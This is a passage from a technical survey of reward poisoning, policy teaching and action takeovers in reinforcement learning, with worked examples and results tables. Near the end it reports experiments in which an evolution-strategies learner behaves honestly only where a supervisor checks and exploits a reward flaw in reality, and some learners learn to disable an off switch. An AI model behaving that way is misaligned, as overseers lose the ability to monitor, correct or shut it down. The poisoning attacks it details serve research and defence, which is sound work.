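
| What the attacker may change | 4 states | 30 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Transitions only | 3.09 | 24.73 | 126.97 |
| Both, except for target actions | 0.06 | 0.34 | 1.27 |
| Both | 8.35 | 64.98 | 273.20 |

The second and fourth problems are not convex, and their solutions are only approximate. With 100 states, exempting the target actions makes the joint problem about 215 times faster to solve.

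For learners that train step by step, the attack's results depended on how the learner explores. Against UCRL, a no-regret algorithm, the share of steps on which the learner deviated from the target policy and the attacker's average cost both kept falling when the attack left the target actions unchanged. Against a Q-learner with a constant exploration parameter of 0.001, both fell at first and then levelled off, because the learner never stops trying other actions. When the attack also altered target actions, the total cost grew in proportion to time.

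These environments are easy to explore. On the four-state chain, 10% of moves go to a random state, so the learner lands in each state on at least 2.5% of steps, whatever actions it chooses. The experiments don't show how well the method works when some states are hard to reach. On the last section's chain, which has no random jumps, the fixed rule was far slower than the adaptive attack.

### Altering a stored dataset

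A learner that trains on a log of past experiences doesn't need to explore. Ma and colleagues study a learner that estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from such a log, then works out the best policy for those estimates. The attacker can edit the recorded rewards before training but leaves the states and actions alone. Because it makes these edits only once, it has no ongoing changes to minimize and no reason to leave the rewards for the target actions unedited.

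This problem is also convex, provided the log contains every action in every state at least once. It has a solution for any target policy, because the attacker can use the earlier method of giving a reward of 1 for target actions and 0 for all others, scaled up if the margin requires it.

The optimal attack usually makes a much smaller change. The size of that change lies between two bounds, both proportional to the margin plus the largest amount by which a target action falls short of the best alternative. Teaching a target that is nearly as good as the best policy therefore takes little change. The total change also grows with the length of the log, because the attacker must shift the average of all the records for an action.

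Ma and colleagues tried two grid worlds and a simulated vehicle. They measured the edits and the original rewards by their Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares:

| Task | Size of the edits | Size of the original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, different route to the goal | 2.64 | 21.61 |
| Grid, more distant of two goals | 0.38 | 11.09 |
| Vehicle, different destination | 0.73 | 112.94 |

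In the grids, the attacker chose new actions only along one route and kept the original best actions everywhere else, which partly explains why the edits were small. The vehicle's log had 400 records, and the edits came to less than 1% of the original rewards.

The attacker could choose only certain policies for the vehicle. The vehicle's controller always sets the force as a linear function of position and velocity, and only some linear functions are optimal for the type of loss function it assumes. Ma and colleagues ensured that their target policy was possible by deriving it from a loss function with a different destination.

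### Forbidding actions instead of choosing a policy

A well-meaning designer may have no particular policy in mind and only want to rule out certain actions, such as those that lead to the edge of a cliff. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, call this admissible policy teaching. The designer changes the rewards so that every policy whose score is close to the best avoids the forbidden actions in all the states it visits. It also wants small changes and a policy that does well under the original rewards, so it minimises

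(size of the changes) − λ × (score under the original rewards)

where λ sets how much performance matters.

Teaching any policy that uses only permitted actions is much harder than teaching one exact policy, even though the designer accepts more outcomes. In the environments Rakhsha and colleagues study, the smallest reward changes that teach a given policy are easy to calculate, but now the designer also has to choose which policy to aim for. Even with only two permitted actions in each of 100 states, there are about 10³⁰ candidates. Banihashem and colleagues prove that finding the smallest changes is NP-hard, and so is finding changes guaranteed to be within a factor close to √(SA) of the smallest, which is about 22 for S = 100 states and A = 5 actions.

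The problem becomes easy if the learner's actions have no effect on where it goes next, since the designer can then deal with each state separately. For other environments, Banihashem and colleagues offer a local search:

1. Start with the permitted policy that scores highest under the original rewards, and calculate the cost of teaching it.
2. Pick a state where the policy's action looks expensive to teach, because it is worth much less than the best action.
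3. Forbid that action too, and find the best policy that remains.
4. If the new policy gives a better overall result, keep it and continue from there. Otherwise try another state.
5. Stop when no state gives an improvement.

They compared the search with two simpler choices: always teaching the best permitted policy, and teaching a permitted policy whose actions are all close to the best in value. The results below are for λ = 1, and lower is better.

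| Environment | Best permitted policy | Small gaps in value | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action that an intruder could hijack | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass that the learner should not walk on | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

The policies show that a learner can follow the rules without doing the task well. In the cliff environment, the policy with small gaps in value moves back and forth between the start and the cell below it, so the learner breaks no rule but never reaches the goal. In the second environment, the local search led the learner to a goal worth 5 although a permitted one was worth 10, because teaching the lesser goal required smaller changes to the rewards. A designer who cares more about performance has to raise λ and accept larger changes.

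### Rewards that are quick to learn from and easy to read

Helpful teachers often just want the learner to find the best policy sooner. Potential-based shaping can do this very well if the potential of each state is its true value. In the two-room example, where both rooms are worth 10, the shaped reward is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 for staying and −1 for moving. The better action now also has the better immediate reward, so the learner doesn't need to look ahead. When Ma and colleagues ran this example, calculating the values took one iteration.

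The drawback is that almost every action in every state gets its own reward, which makes the rewards hard for a person to check. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a method called ExpRD that limits how many states may have rewards. To rule out "reward bugs", ExpRD also requires that any policy that is best under the designed rewards is best under the original ones.

Among the rewards that satisfy this condition, ExpRD searches for the most informative. It calculates how far each wrong action falls behind the right one when only the next few rewards count, for horizons such as 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. It penalizes a design whenever this gap is smaller than the true long-run gap, so good rewards expose a mistake soon after the learner makes it. The method repeatedly adds the state that helps most. Each test of a state requires solving a concave problem, which is as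 easy as a convex one, and choosing five states on a 49-state grid takes about 230 tests.

On that grid, which has four rooms and a single reward at the goal, a Q-learner trained with several reward designs. A handmade design, which gave +1 for the best action and −1 for the others in five important states, led the learner to a poor policy. ExpRD avoided this by putting different rewards on the same five states. When ExpRD chose the states itself, three were enough for similar performance. In a second task, the learner had to fetch a key before going to the goal. It failed to learn from the original rewards but learned well from ExpRD's, even when only five states in a simplified version of the task carried rewards.

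The method assumes that fewer rewards are easier to understand. That is plausible, but the experiments measured how fast a program learned, not whether people could understand the rewards.

### A learner that suspects altered rewards

A learner that trusts altered rewards can do arbitrarily badly under the true ones. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) gives the learner a way to limit this damage. It assumes that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured by Euclidean distance, that gives the target policy its margin.

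An attacker who changes the rewards no more than necessary leaves evidence of which rival policies it had to suppress, because each ends up scoring exactly the margin below the target. The learner can find the target by computing the best policy under the rewards it sees, then list the rivals that differ from it in one state and score exactly the margin below it. The true rewards may have favoured these rivals by any amount.

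The earlier choice between "stay" and "dock", with true rewards of 1 and 0, shows how the defence works. To make docking win by 0.1, the attacker lowers the reward for staying to 0.45 and raises the reward for docking to 0.55. If the learner sees these altered rewards and knows the margin is 0.1, it can infer that the true rewards are 0.45 + x and 0.55 − x, for some unknown x ≥ 0.

A learner that always docks could then lose any amount, because x has no upper limit. If it stays and docks equally often, x cancels out and it earns 0.5 on average. Staying more often would lower its earnings when x is zero. Choosing each action with equal probability is therefore the best policy for the worst case. Here it earns 0.5, compared with 0 for the undefended learner and 1 for the true optimum.

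In larger environments, the learner maximises its score under the rewards it sees, subject to one linear condition for each suspicious rival. These conditions ensure that the unknown amounts can only help the learner. Banihashem and colleagues prove that its true score is then at least as high as the score it calculates from the altered rewards, so it has a guaranteed minimum score without seeing the true rewards.

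The guarantee does not mean that the defence always beats giving in. In some environments, the defensive policy can do worse than the attacker's target. Where it does help, it may recover only part of the loss. On a four-state chain, the undefended learner had a true score of −0.42, the defended one 0.03, and the best policy 0.34. (The figure's caption gives the target policy's true and altered scores in the wrong order.)

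The learner also has to guess the attacker's margin, or at least an upper limit on it. If its limit is too low, it finds no suspicious rivals and adopts the target policy as if it had no defence. If the limit is high and nobody has altered the rewards, it may reject the best policy. If 0.45 and 0.55 had been the true rewards in the example, the cautious learner would have earned 0.5 instead of 0.55.

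An attacker who knows about the defence can choose a margin above the learner's limit, although this requires larger changes. Random noise in the rewards also causes problems, because rivals are no longer exactly at the margin. In the experiments, noise added after the attack hurt the defence more than noise added before it. A wider tolerance made the defence more robust to noise but could lower its score without noise. The guarantee also doesn't cover other forms of attack, such as those that leave the target actions untouched.

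The defence also hinders helpful teachers. If an engineer altered the same two rewards to encourage docking, which protects the battery, the cautious learner would still dock only half the time.

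## What the teacher must know and observe about the learner

NavTeach reads the learner's Q-table before every override, while a teacher who alters the environment once never observes the learner. Most real teachers have a level of access between these two. An engineer can usually inspect the program being trained, but a dog trainer sees only what the dog does. A seller who posts fake reviews on a shopping site knows neither the site's ranking algorithm nor the market it learns from.

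| What the teacher has | What it can still promise | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The Q-table, the update rule and the environment | The exact target policy, in close to the fewest steps possible in the worst case | Nothing |
| The environment, but not the update rule | The target policy on all but a shrinking share of steps, if the learner is a no-regret learner | The speed that comes from fitting each reward to the Q-table |
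| The environment and the learner's actions, but not what the learner values | Incentives that work, after some that fail | The cost of the failed offers |
| Only the states, actions and rewards as they occur | The same as in the second row, but only for later learners | The first learners, whose training goes into exploring the environment |

### Seeing the table without knowing the rule

A teacher who sees the Q-table of a Q-learner can work out its settings. With V′ for the highest entry in the next state's row, the update is equivalent to

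change in Q(s, a) = α × (r − Q(s, a)) + αγ × V′

The only unknowns are α and αγ, so two updates are usually enough. Suppose the robot's entry for "stay" and V′ are both 1, and the entry falls to 0.95 after a reward of 0. With the same V′, a reward of 1 then raises it to 1.425. The two equations are −0.05 = −α + αγ and 0.475 = 0.05α + αγ, which give α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. This works only if the teacher knows that the learner is a Q-learner and that its settings stay constant.

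Human teachers are unlikely to do this arithmetic, so Chuang and colleagues ran experiments with simulated dogs to find out what teachers assume instead. Each dog started next to the door it had to learn to walk to, so the teacher had to lure it away before teaching it to come back, as NavTeach would. Participants could see the dog's table and current policy on a display called a "brain scanner", but they did not know the learning algorithm. Each participant trained three dogs of the same kind.

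An optimal teacher can provably teach all the Q-learners equally fast, so any difference in success should come from the people. The 2021 version of the study extends the proof to an "action-signalling" learner, which keeps a probability for each action in each state and ignores the next state. A reward makes the last action more or less probable and rescales the others by a common factor, so their order stays the same. A teacher can therefore give the last action any rank, as with a Q-learner, and can keep both kinds of learner in step.

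The 2021 version analysed 915 dogs trained by 305 participants, out of 330 recruited:

| Learner | Successfully trained | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 56% | 18.3 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 51% | 18.9 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 42% | 18.5 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 28% | 17.2 |
| Action-signalling | 35% | 17.6 |
| Any of these, with an optimal teacher | 100% | 11 |

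The differences in steps are not statistically significant. The success rate is significantly higher for γ = 0 than for γ = 0.9 or the action-signalling learner. It is also higher for γ = 0.1 than for γ = 0.9. The Q-learners rank in the same order as in the 2020 preprint, although the 2021 version did not exclude dogs that learned unusually fast.

Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect a shortsighted student, one that judges an action only by the reward that follows it. That fits the results, because this wrong assumption would do no harm when γ is 0 and more harm as γ rises. But the researchers also gave some participants a preview, in which the table changed as the participants moved the slider, before they committed to a reward. The others saw the effect only afterwards. If the main problem were a wrong idea of what a reward does, the preview should have raised the success rate,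 but it had no significant effect on success. Participants with the preview did need somewhat fewer steps when they succeeded.

The slider's limits of −1 and 1 are also part of the explanation. With α = 0.9 and γ = 0, the harshest punishment brings any entry down to −0.8 or lower, so one reward can undo any earlier mistake. With γ = 0.9 and a next state worth 2, the same punishment raises an entry from zero to 0.9 × (−1 + 1.8) = 0.72. A participant who has been generous may then be unable to discourage the dog, however well they understand it.

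The action-signalling learner has a similar problem. It ranks actions by the sum of all the rewards they have received, so the teacher needs three punishments of −1 to cancel three rewards of 1. This learner is harder to teach within the slider's range because the task requires the teacher to reverse earlier lessons.

Participants responded to the dogs' progress. In the preprint's simulations, 1,000 learners received each participant's rewards for each action on each tile in shuffled order, and none reached the target policy.

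### Knowing the environment but not the update rule

The fixed alterations in the last section steer any no-regret learner, whatever its update rule. If the attacker leaves the target actions' rewards alone, changes the others by at most Δ and pays an extra λ for each step off the target, its average cost per step is at most

(Δ + λ) × (share of steps off the target)

If Δ is 2, λ is 1 and the learner departs from the target on 1% of steps, the cost is at most 0.03 per step.

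A teacher can instead assume that the learner's update rule has a particular form. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents Under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) study a group of agents whose next policy depends only on their current policy and the current rewards. They argue that no-regret learning requires careful use of the whole history, whereas people rely heavily on recent experience. An ordinary Q-learner does not fit this assumption, because two Q-tables can produce the same policy now but different policies after the same reward.

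The teacher, or mediator, knows the environment and sees the agents' policies at every step. It can add to the agents' rewards but cannot reduce them. It does not know which rule the agents use to update their policies, but it has a finite list of candidates that includes the true one. It can simulate every candidate any number of times, but it gets only one attempt with the real agents and cannot reset them.

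The mediator therefore uses the simulations to find a strategy in advance. The strategy maximises the average, over all the candidates, of

β × (quality of the agents' final policy) − (total payments)

where β sets how much the outcome matters. The strategy may depend on everything the agents have done so far, so it can include small tests that show which candidate is the true one.

Huang and colleagues prove that no other strategy does at least as well as the best one in cost and outcome under every candidate and better under at least one. They also bound how far the final policy can fall short. To guarantee a shortfall of about g under each of n candidates, β must be large enough and some strategy must achieve a shortfall of g/n under all of them. The division by n is necessary because the average shortfall can be small even when the shortfall under one candidate is large. With two candidates,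 a guarantee of 0.01 requires a strategy that achieves 0.005. With 59,049 candidates, as in one of their experiments, it requires about 0.00000017.

Such strategies exist for some common update rules, including natural policy gradient, which shifts probability towards actions that do better than average. With enough steps and large enough payments, the mediator can bring agents that use these rules as close as it likes to the desired outcome. If the rule is unknown, the mediator must also identify it in time. When some payment always makes the candidate rules react measurably differently, the number of steps needed to identify the rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

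Their main test is the stag hunt, a game in which two players each choose to hunt or gather. If both hunt they get 5 each, and if both gather they get 2 each. A player who hunts alone gets 0 while the other gets 4. When both make the same choice, neither gains by being the only one to switch, so the players can get stuck gathering. The mediator had 500 steps to make them both hunt, and did not know whether the players' average learning rate was 0.7 or 1.0. The table shows how often each strategy came within 0.01 of the best outcome, and how much it paid.

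| Mediator's strategy | Slow learners (0.7) | Fast learners (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99%, cost 10.6 | 100%, cost 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13%, cost 7.6 | 100%, cost 5.6 |
| Infers the speed from the players' reactions | 87%, cost 10.5 | 99%, cost 6.1 |

Wrongly assuming that the players learn fast is disastrous, while wrongly assuming that they learn slowly only wastes money. The strategy that infers how fast they learn saves most of that money, but it fails on 13% of runs with slow learners. A mediator who cares mainly about success would do better to assume from the start that the players learn slowly.

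The list of candidates can also be too long for this method. In another experiment, ten players could each be one of three types, which gives 59,049 combinations. Some types learned more slowly once the payments exceeded a threshold, because slow progress prolonged the payments. Below the threshold all the types behaved alike, so the mediator had to pay more than that to tell them apart.

For this case Huang and colleagues split the work into two stages. The mediator first chooses payments that best reveal the players' types, then treats its best guess as the truth. It identified the types almost perfectly after 30 steps, compared with more than 300 when it chose payments at random.

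### Seeing only what the learner does

A teacher can sometimes observe the learner's behaviour instead of its policy. Huang and colleagues also built a grid version of the stag hunt in which the players were neural networks with thousands of parameters. The mediator observed only their recent moves, yet it steered them from hunting hares to hunting the stag. However, it had been prepared using simulated players with a known update rule.

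Teaching is harder when the teacher does not know what the learner values. A Q-learner in the protocol responds only to the rewards it receives, so a teacher who replaces those rewards does not need to know the original ones. But a teacher who can only add incentives must know how strongly the learner prefers other options to the target policy. Asking the learner may not help, because few people could assign a numerical value to every state or policy.

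Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, infer an agent's hidden rewards from its responses to incentives. The agent already follows the policy that is best for its own rewards plus whatever the teacher offers, rather than learning by trial and error.

1. It keeps the set of all reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour so far.
2. It picks one of them as a guess, and calculates incentives that would produce the desired policy if the guess were right.
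3. It offers these incentives and watches what the agent does.
4. If the agent follows the desired policy, the teacher can stop.
5. Otherwise the guess was wrong. The teacher removes every reward function that conflicts with the response, and returns to line 2.

Suppose a robot values staying over docking by some amount between 0 and 8, and the true amount is 5.2. The teacher guesses just under 4 and offers a reward of 4 for docking. The robot stays, so the amount is at least 4. The teacher then offers 6 and the robot docks, as the teacher wanted, which shows that the amount is at most 6. To look for a smaller reward that works, the teacher can then offer 5, but the robot stays. These three offers narrow the range from a width of 8 to a width of 1, and ten would narrow it to less than 0.01.

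With many states, a single response can reveal much more, because a full policy shows that the chosen action in each state is at least as good as every alternative there. With 100 states and five actions in each, that gives 400 inequalities. This helps explain why Zhang and Parkes could generally find the best incentives within a few rounds in their experiments.

Their teacher has limited incentives to offer and wants the agent to follow whichever policy is most valuable to the teacher. They prove that finding this policy within the limit is NP-hard. Teaching a policy chosen in advance is easier. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) does this with a linear program when the agent's rewards are known. When the rewards are unknown, the number of rounds grows only logarithmically under certain conditions, as in the halving example.

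Fast elicitation can be expensive, because each refused offer has a cost. *Incentive Decision Processes* (Reddi and Brunskill, 2012) gives the example of a landlord who pays for a tenant's heating and offers the tenant money to accept a lower thermostat setting. Suppose heating costs the landlord 10 a month at the tenant's usual setting and 2 at the lower one. The least the tenant will accept for the lower setting is 1, 2, 3 or 4 a month, each equally likely.

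If only one month remains, the landlord should offer 4. This costs 6 for certain, whereas offering 2 costs 7 on average because the tenant refuses it half the time. Offering 4 every month for ten months costs 60. A landlord who offers 2 in the first month, then 1 if the tenant accepted or 3 if the tenant refused, and then the lowest amount the tenant is known to accept pays 50 on average.

Reddi and Brunskill show how to calculate the best sequence of offers efficiently when there is a single alternative action. Each answer only raises the bottom or lowers the top of the range of possible amounts, so with 20 possible amounts the landlord has at most 210 ranges to plan for. The method relies on the tenant judging each offer separately. A tenant who looked ahead could refuse 2 in order to get 4 later, and the landlord would wrongly conclude that 2 was too little.

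A similar division exists in teaching by demonstration. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) compares two teachers of a learner that infers rewards from demonstrations. The omniscient teacher knows the learner's update rule and current parameters, and picks the demonstration that moves those parameters closest to the target. The black-box teacher has only a noisy estimate of the learner's policy. In a simulated driving task, the learner learned much faster from both teachers than from random demonstrations, and the black-box teacher did nearly as well as the omniscient one. The paper gives a convergence proof only for the omniscient teacher.

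### U2: knowing neither the environment nor the algorithm

Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker that starts without knowing the environment's rewards or transition probabilities, or the learners' algorithms. It knows the lists of states and actions, the discount factor, the distribution of start states and a limit on the noise in the rewards. It can only watch the states, actions and rewards as they occur, and change the rewards.

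The U2 method needs many learners, which enter the same environment one after another and train for T steps each. It uses the first learners to explore the environment, then steers the rest to the target policy.

During exploration, the attacker replaces every reward with 0 or 1, chosen at random with equal probability. All actions are then equally good, but the learner can find this out only by trying them. If it neglected one action, it could not distinguish this environment from one in which that action was slightly better than the others. In that other environment, it would sometimes miss the best policy, which contradicts the assumption that it reliably finds nearly optimal ones.

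The learner must try each action more often when the difference between actions is smaller. It takes roughly 100 tosses to distinguish a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from a fair one, but roughly 10,000 if the coin lands heads 51% of the time. A learner with a stronger guarantee can detect smaller differences, so it also collects more data for the attacker.

After each learner, the attacker estimates the rewards and transition probabilities and calculates how far off each estimate could be. It then works out the reward cuts it would need in the worst case. In the last section's example, the target was worth 5.0, the rival action 5.8, the rival policy spent 40% of its time in the state, and a margin of 0.1 required a cut of 1.05. Suppose the attacker knows only that the target is worth at least 4.9, the rival action at most 5.9, and the share of time is at least 35%. It then needs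 a cut of

5.9 − 4.9 + 0.1/0.35 = 1.29

The extra 0.24 is due to the attacker's uncertainty. The attacker stops exploring once it can guarantee that no cut exceeds the necessary one by more than a chosen amount m. From then on, it applies the same cuts to every remaining learner. An attacker that already has enough records of other learners' behaviour can skip the exploration.

Rakhsha and colleagues compare this cost with that of an attacker who knows the environment. Once the steering begins, the bound on U2's average cost per step is higher by only m times the share of steps on which learners don't follow the target. If m is 0.2 and that share is 1%, the difference is 0.002. The cost is larger during exploration, because the attacker replaces every reward and the learners don't follow the target. But the number of exploring learners grows only with the logarithm of the total, so their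 contribution to the average cost shrinks towards zero as more learners arrive.

"Near the white-box cost" therefore applies to a large population of learners. An attacker with a single learner would have none left to steer after exploring, and a helpful teacher would have to use its first learners for exploration instead of teaching them. The white-box attack in the comparison is also fixed and never reads the Q-table, so U2 does not match the speed of the Fast Adaptive Attack.

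The stopping rule also requires a lot of data. Suppose there are two rooms, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards spanning a range of 1, a noise parameter of 1, and m = 1. With 1,000 learners and U2's failure parameter at 0.05, the attacker cannot stop exploring until it has about 15 million records of each action in each room. With a discount factor of 0.99, it needs about 10,000 times as many. The rule is designed for the worst case, and an attacker willing to accept more risk could probably stop much sooner.

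Like the methods it builds on, U2 also requires that every policy visit every state and that the learners be efficient. The proof requires each learner to find a policy whose return is very close to the best, and to fail less than once in 8SA attempts, or once in 4,000 with 100 states and five actions. The black-box attacker therefore needs a better learner than a white-box attacker does. NavTeach works on a crude Q-learner that might never solve the environment alone.

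### Learning the environment while steering

Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, drop the separate exploration phase because they consider it hard to decide when to switch. U2, however, has an explicit rule for this, with a proof. Their attacker targets a single learner and changes both rewards and next states. It must know which next states are possible after each action, but it does not know their probabilities.

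The attacker sometimes replaces the next state with one drawn at random from the possible ones. Suppose moving leads to the hall 90% of the time and to the study 10%. If the attacker replaces half the outcomes, the hall's probability becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. This can make outcomes more even, but it cannot push the learner towards the worst room, which a Level 3 teacher could do.

For each action in each state, the attacker keeps a planned reward, a planned replacement rate and the Q-value it wants the learner to reach. After each batch of experience, it adjusts all three, aiming to keep the changes small and to avoid a penalty that applies whenever a rival action's Q-value is not far enough below the target action's. The penalty grows over time until it outweighs everything else.

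Li and colleagues tested the method on a Q-learner in a small maze. Without interference, the learner moved right at one square to avoid penalty squares, but the attacker wanted it to move down through them. Over five runs, the learner's final value for "down" exceeded its values for the alternatives by an average of 1.0, exactly the chosen margin.

In every round of the maze test, the environment supplied one experience for each action in each state, so the attacker never had to get the learner to explore, which is the main difficulty U2 addresses. The test shows that an attacker can estimate and steer at the same time when data is plentiful, but there is no proof yet that the tested method converges. U2 is still the method with a guarantee when the data depends on the learner's choices.

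### Steering a large population

*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) also combines exploration and steering. A mediator steers a very large population of agents. The rest of the population's behavior can affect an agent's rewards, as when drivers choose between roads, but not its transition probabilities. The mediator knows neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities. After each round, it sees how the population was distributed over states and actions, and the path of one randomly chosen agent.

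The theory assumes a stronger form of no-regret instead of a known update rule. Each agent's average loss must become small over every long stretch of rounds, not just over the whole run. Otherwise, an agent that had done well under the mediator's old incentives could ignore new ones for a long time.

The mediator keeps a set of plausible environments, as in U2. It picks the policy that would give the best outcome in the most favourable of them, and pays the agents to follow it. Either the outcome is as good as hoped, or the agents' behaviour supplies data that rules out that environment. The mediator changes the target policy only when the number of records for some state-action pair has doubled, which gives the agents time to adapt.

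Widmer and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best outcome shrinks to zero. For agents that use online gradient descent, a standard method, the total shortfall over T rounds grows like T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore falls like 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

The average payment also shrinks to zero if the agents have no rewards of their own, but generally not if they do, because this mediator can pay but cannot fine. In the earlier choice between staying, worth 1, and docking, worth 0, an attacker could teach docking with a small total change to the rewards by lowering the reward for staying. A mediator that can only pay must give at least 1 for docking on every step for as long as it wants the agent to dock.

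## Taking over actions and start states when the learner is a neural network

Many tasks have too many states for a Q-table. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) trained learners on a version of Pac-Man whose maze has 1,293 locations. The player and four ghosts can occupy those locations in about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ ways, before counting which food pellets are left. Learners for such tasks compute their values or action probabilities from a limited set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A neural network may have billions of weights, but it uses many of the same ones in every state.

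### Why the guarantees for tables do not carry over

NavTeach relies on each update changing a single entry. With shared weights, an update for one state also changes the values of other states, so the learner can go back to choosing the wrong action in a state that the teacher has finished teaching.

Suppose the cleaning robot's value for docking is w × 1.0 in the kitchen and w × 1.2 in the hall, where w is a single weight, and its value for staying is always 0.5. The target policy is to dock in the kitchen and stay in the hall. When w is 0.4, docking has a value of 0.4 in the kitchen and 0.48 in the hall, so the robot stays in both rooms. The teacher rewards docking in the kitchen until w reaches 0.6, but this also raises the value of docking in the hall to 0.72, so the robot now docks in both rooms. To make it stay in the hall, the teacher has to bring w below about 0.42, but the robot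 docks in the kitchen only if w is above 0.5, so no value of w produces the target policy.

A large network has enough weights to represent almost any target policy, but each update also changes the values of other states in ways that are hard to predict. The "maintain" reward still works in the simplest case, because it leaves no error to correct, so the weights don't change. However, deep Q-networks, the usual neural version of Q-learning, store each experience and train on it again later, when the values have changed and the reward no longer matches them.

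Policy-gradient learners may have no action values to rank. Their network outputs a probability for each action. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than a baseline, and less likely if it led to less. A common baseline is the average reward of several attempts at the same task. If eight attempts all earn 5, or all earn −5, the probabilities don't change. The teacher therefore can't calculate one reward that ranks an action first, as it can with a Q-table. The learner also keeps some chance of taking every action, so the teacher needs a less strict goal, such as a high probability of the target action in the states the learner visits.

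Planning the overrides also becomes harder. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) point out that the optimisation problems behind attacks on tabular learners grow with the number of states and actions. When a state consists of continuous measurements such as position and speed, the number of states is infinite, and nobody can then guarantee that a solution is close to the best one.

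### Which action gets the credit

When a teacher takes over an action, the learner could update on either the action it chose or the one it carried out.

Suppose the robot's current values are 0.6 for staying and 0.4 for docking. The episode ends after one step, the learning rate is 0.5, and the reward is 1 for docking and 0.2 for staying. The robot chooses to stay, but the teacher makes it dock. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list four ways to record such an event. The table shows the robot's values after each. Where a method penalizes the robot for needing the takeover, the penalty is 1.

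| What the learner records | Stay | Dock | Policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action, reward received | 0.8 | 0.4 | stay |
| Chosen action, reward received minus the penalty | 0.3 | 0.4 | dock |
| Executed action, reward received | 0.6 | 0.7 | dock |
| Both of the previous two records | 0.3 | 0.7 | dock |

With the first kind of record, the robot credits staying with a reward that docking earned. If the takeovers continue, the value of staying approaches 1 and the robot has no reason to change. Once the teacher leaves, it still stays and earns 0.2.

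The teachers in earlier sections differ on which action the learner must credit. The Level 1 teacher of Zhang and colleagues can finish a state in one visit only if the learner credits the executed action. The attacker of Rangi and colleagues needs the robot to credit the action it chose, because otherwise making the robot stay would not lower the value of choosing to move.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study such takeovers when they continue throughout training. They prove that a Q-learner that updates its values for the executed actions converges to the best policy for the environment without takeovers, as long as it experiences every action in every state infinitely often. A supervisor who only wants to prevent accidents can therefore step in without changing the policy the learner converges to. But a teacher with a different target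 policy can't make the learner converge to it by taking over actions alone, and must also change rewards or transitions.

Orseau and Armstrong had already proved a similar result in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) for a human operator who interrupts a robot. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, it expects less reward from going outside and may learn to stay indoors.

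Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning avoids this problem but SARSA does not. SARSA updates on the action the robot actually takes next, so its values include the effect of future interruptions. In their counterexample, the best course of action is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 when the operator interrupts at least half the time. A safer alternative is worth 1.8, so SARSA learns that instead. Their corrected version, Safe Sarsa, updates on an action drawn from the learner's own policy, even if the operator prevented it.

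These guarantees require the learner to try the forbidden actions occasionally. If a teacher always stops the robot from driving down the stairs, a learner that credits executed actions never experiences driving down them, and its estimate for that action may stay wrong. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let each interruption fail with a probability that shrinks over time. Their proof allows, for example, a probability of 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the number of steps. With that schedule, about 7% of interruptions still fail after a million steps, which would be unacceptable near real stairs.

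Other learners do take account of takeovers, sometimes in worrying ways. Langlois and Everitt tested this by giving a learner a choice between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the task as intended earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in either. If the learner chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the learner abort the real task and lose 3 points.

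| Learner | Task it chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Reward in the chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and the equivalent of Safe Sarsa | real | exploits | tries to exploit | −3 |
| Ordinary SARSA | simulated | exploits | tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | real | honest | exploits | 3 |

Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those that score well, produced a learner that behaved honestly exactly where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning is preferable despite its low score, because its behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious. In another test, ordinary SARSA and evolution strategies learned to disable an off switch, while the other two learners left it alone. Ignoring takeovers also has a drawback. The learners that did so drank whisky that made their later actions partly random.

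Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradients, can ignore interruptions. The difficulty is that the usual policy-gradient update assumes the learner's own policy picked the action. Krasowski and colleagues therefore suggest that these learners are better suited to crediting the action they chose, and learners such as Q-learning to crediting the action that was executed. But a learner that credits the action it chose is in effect treating the teacher as part of the environment. Many learners also have a critic, a separate network that estimates values, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training it on the executed action.

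Krasowski and colleagues also compared ways of keeping a learner safe on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms. Replacing unsafe actions with safe ones worked best on average, and penalizing the learner for each intervention improved training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that the learner can still come to depend on the safety filter and perform badly without it. This matters only if the teacher stops filtering actions after training.

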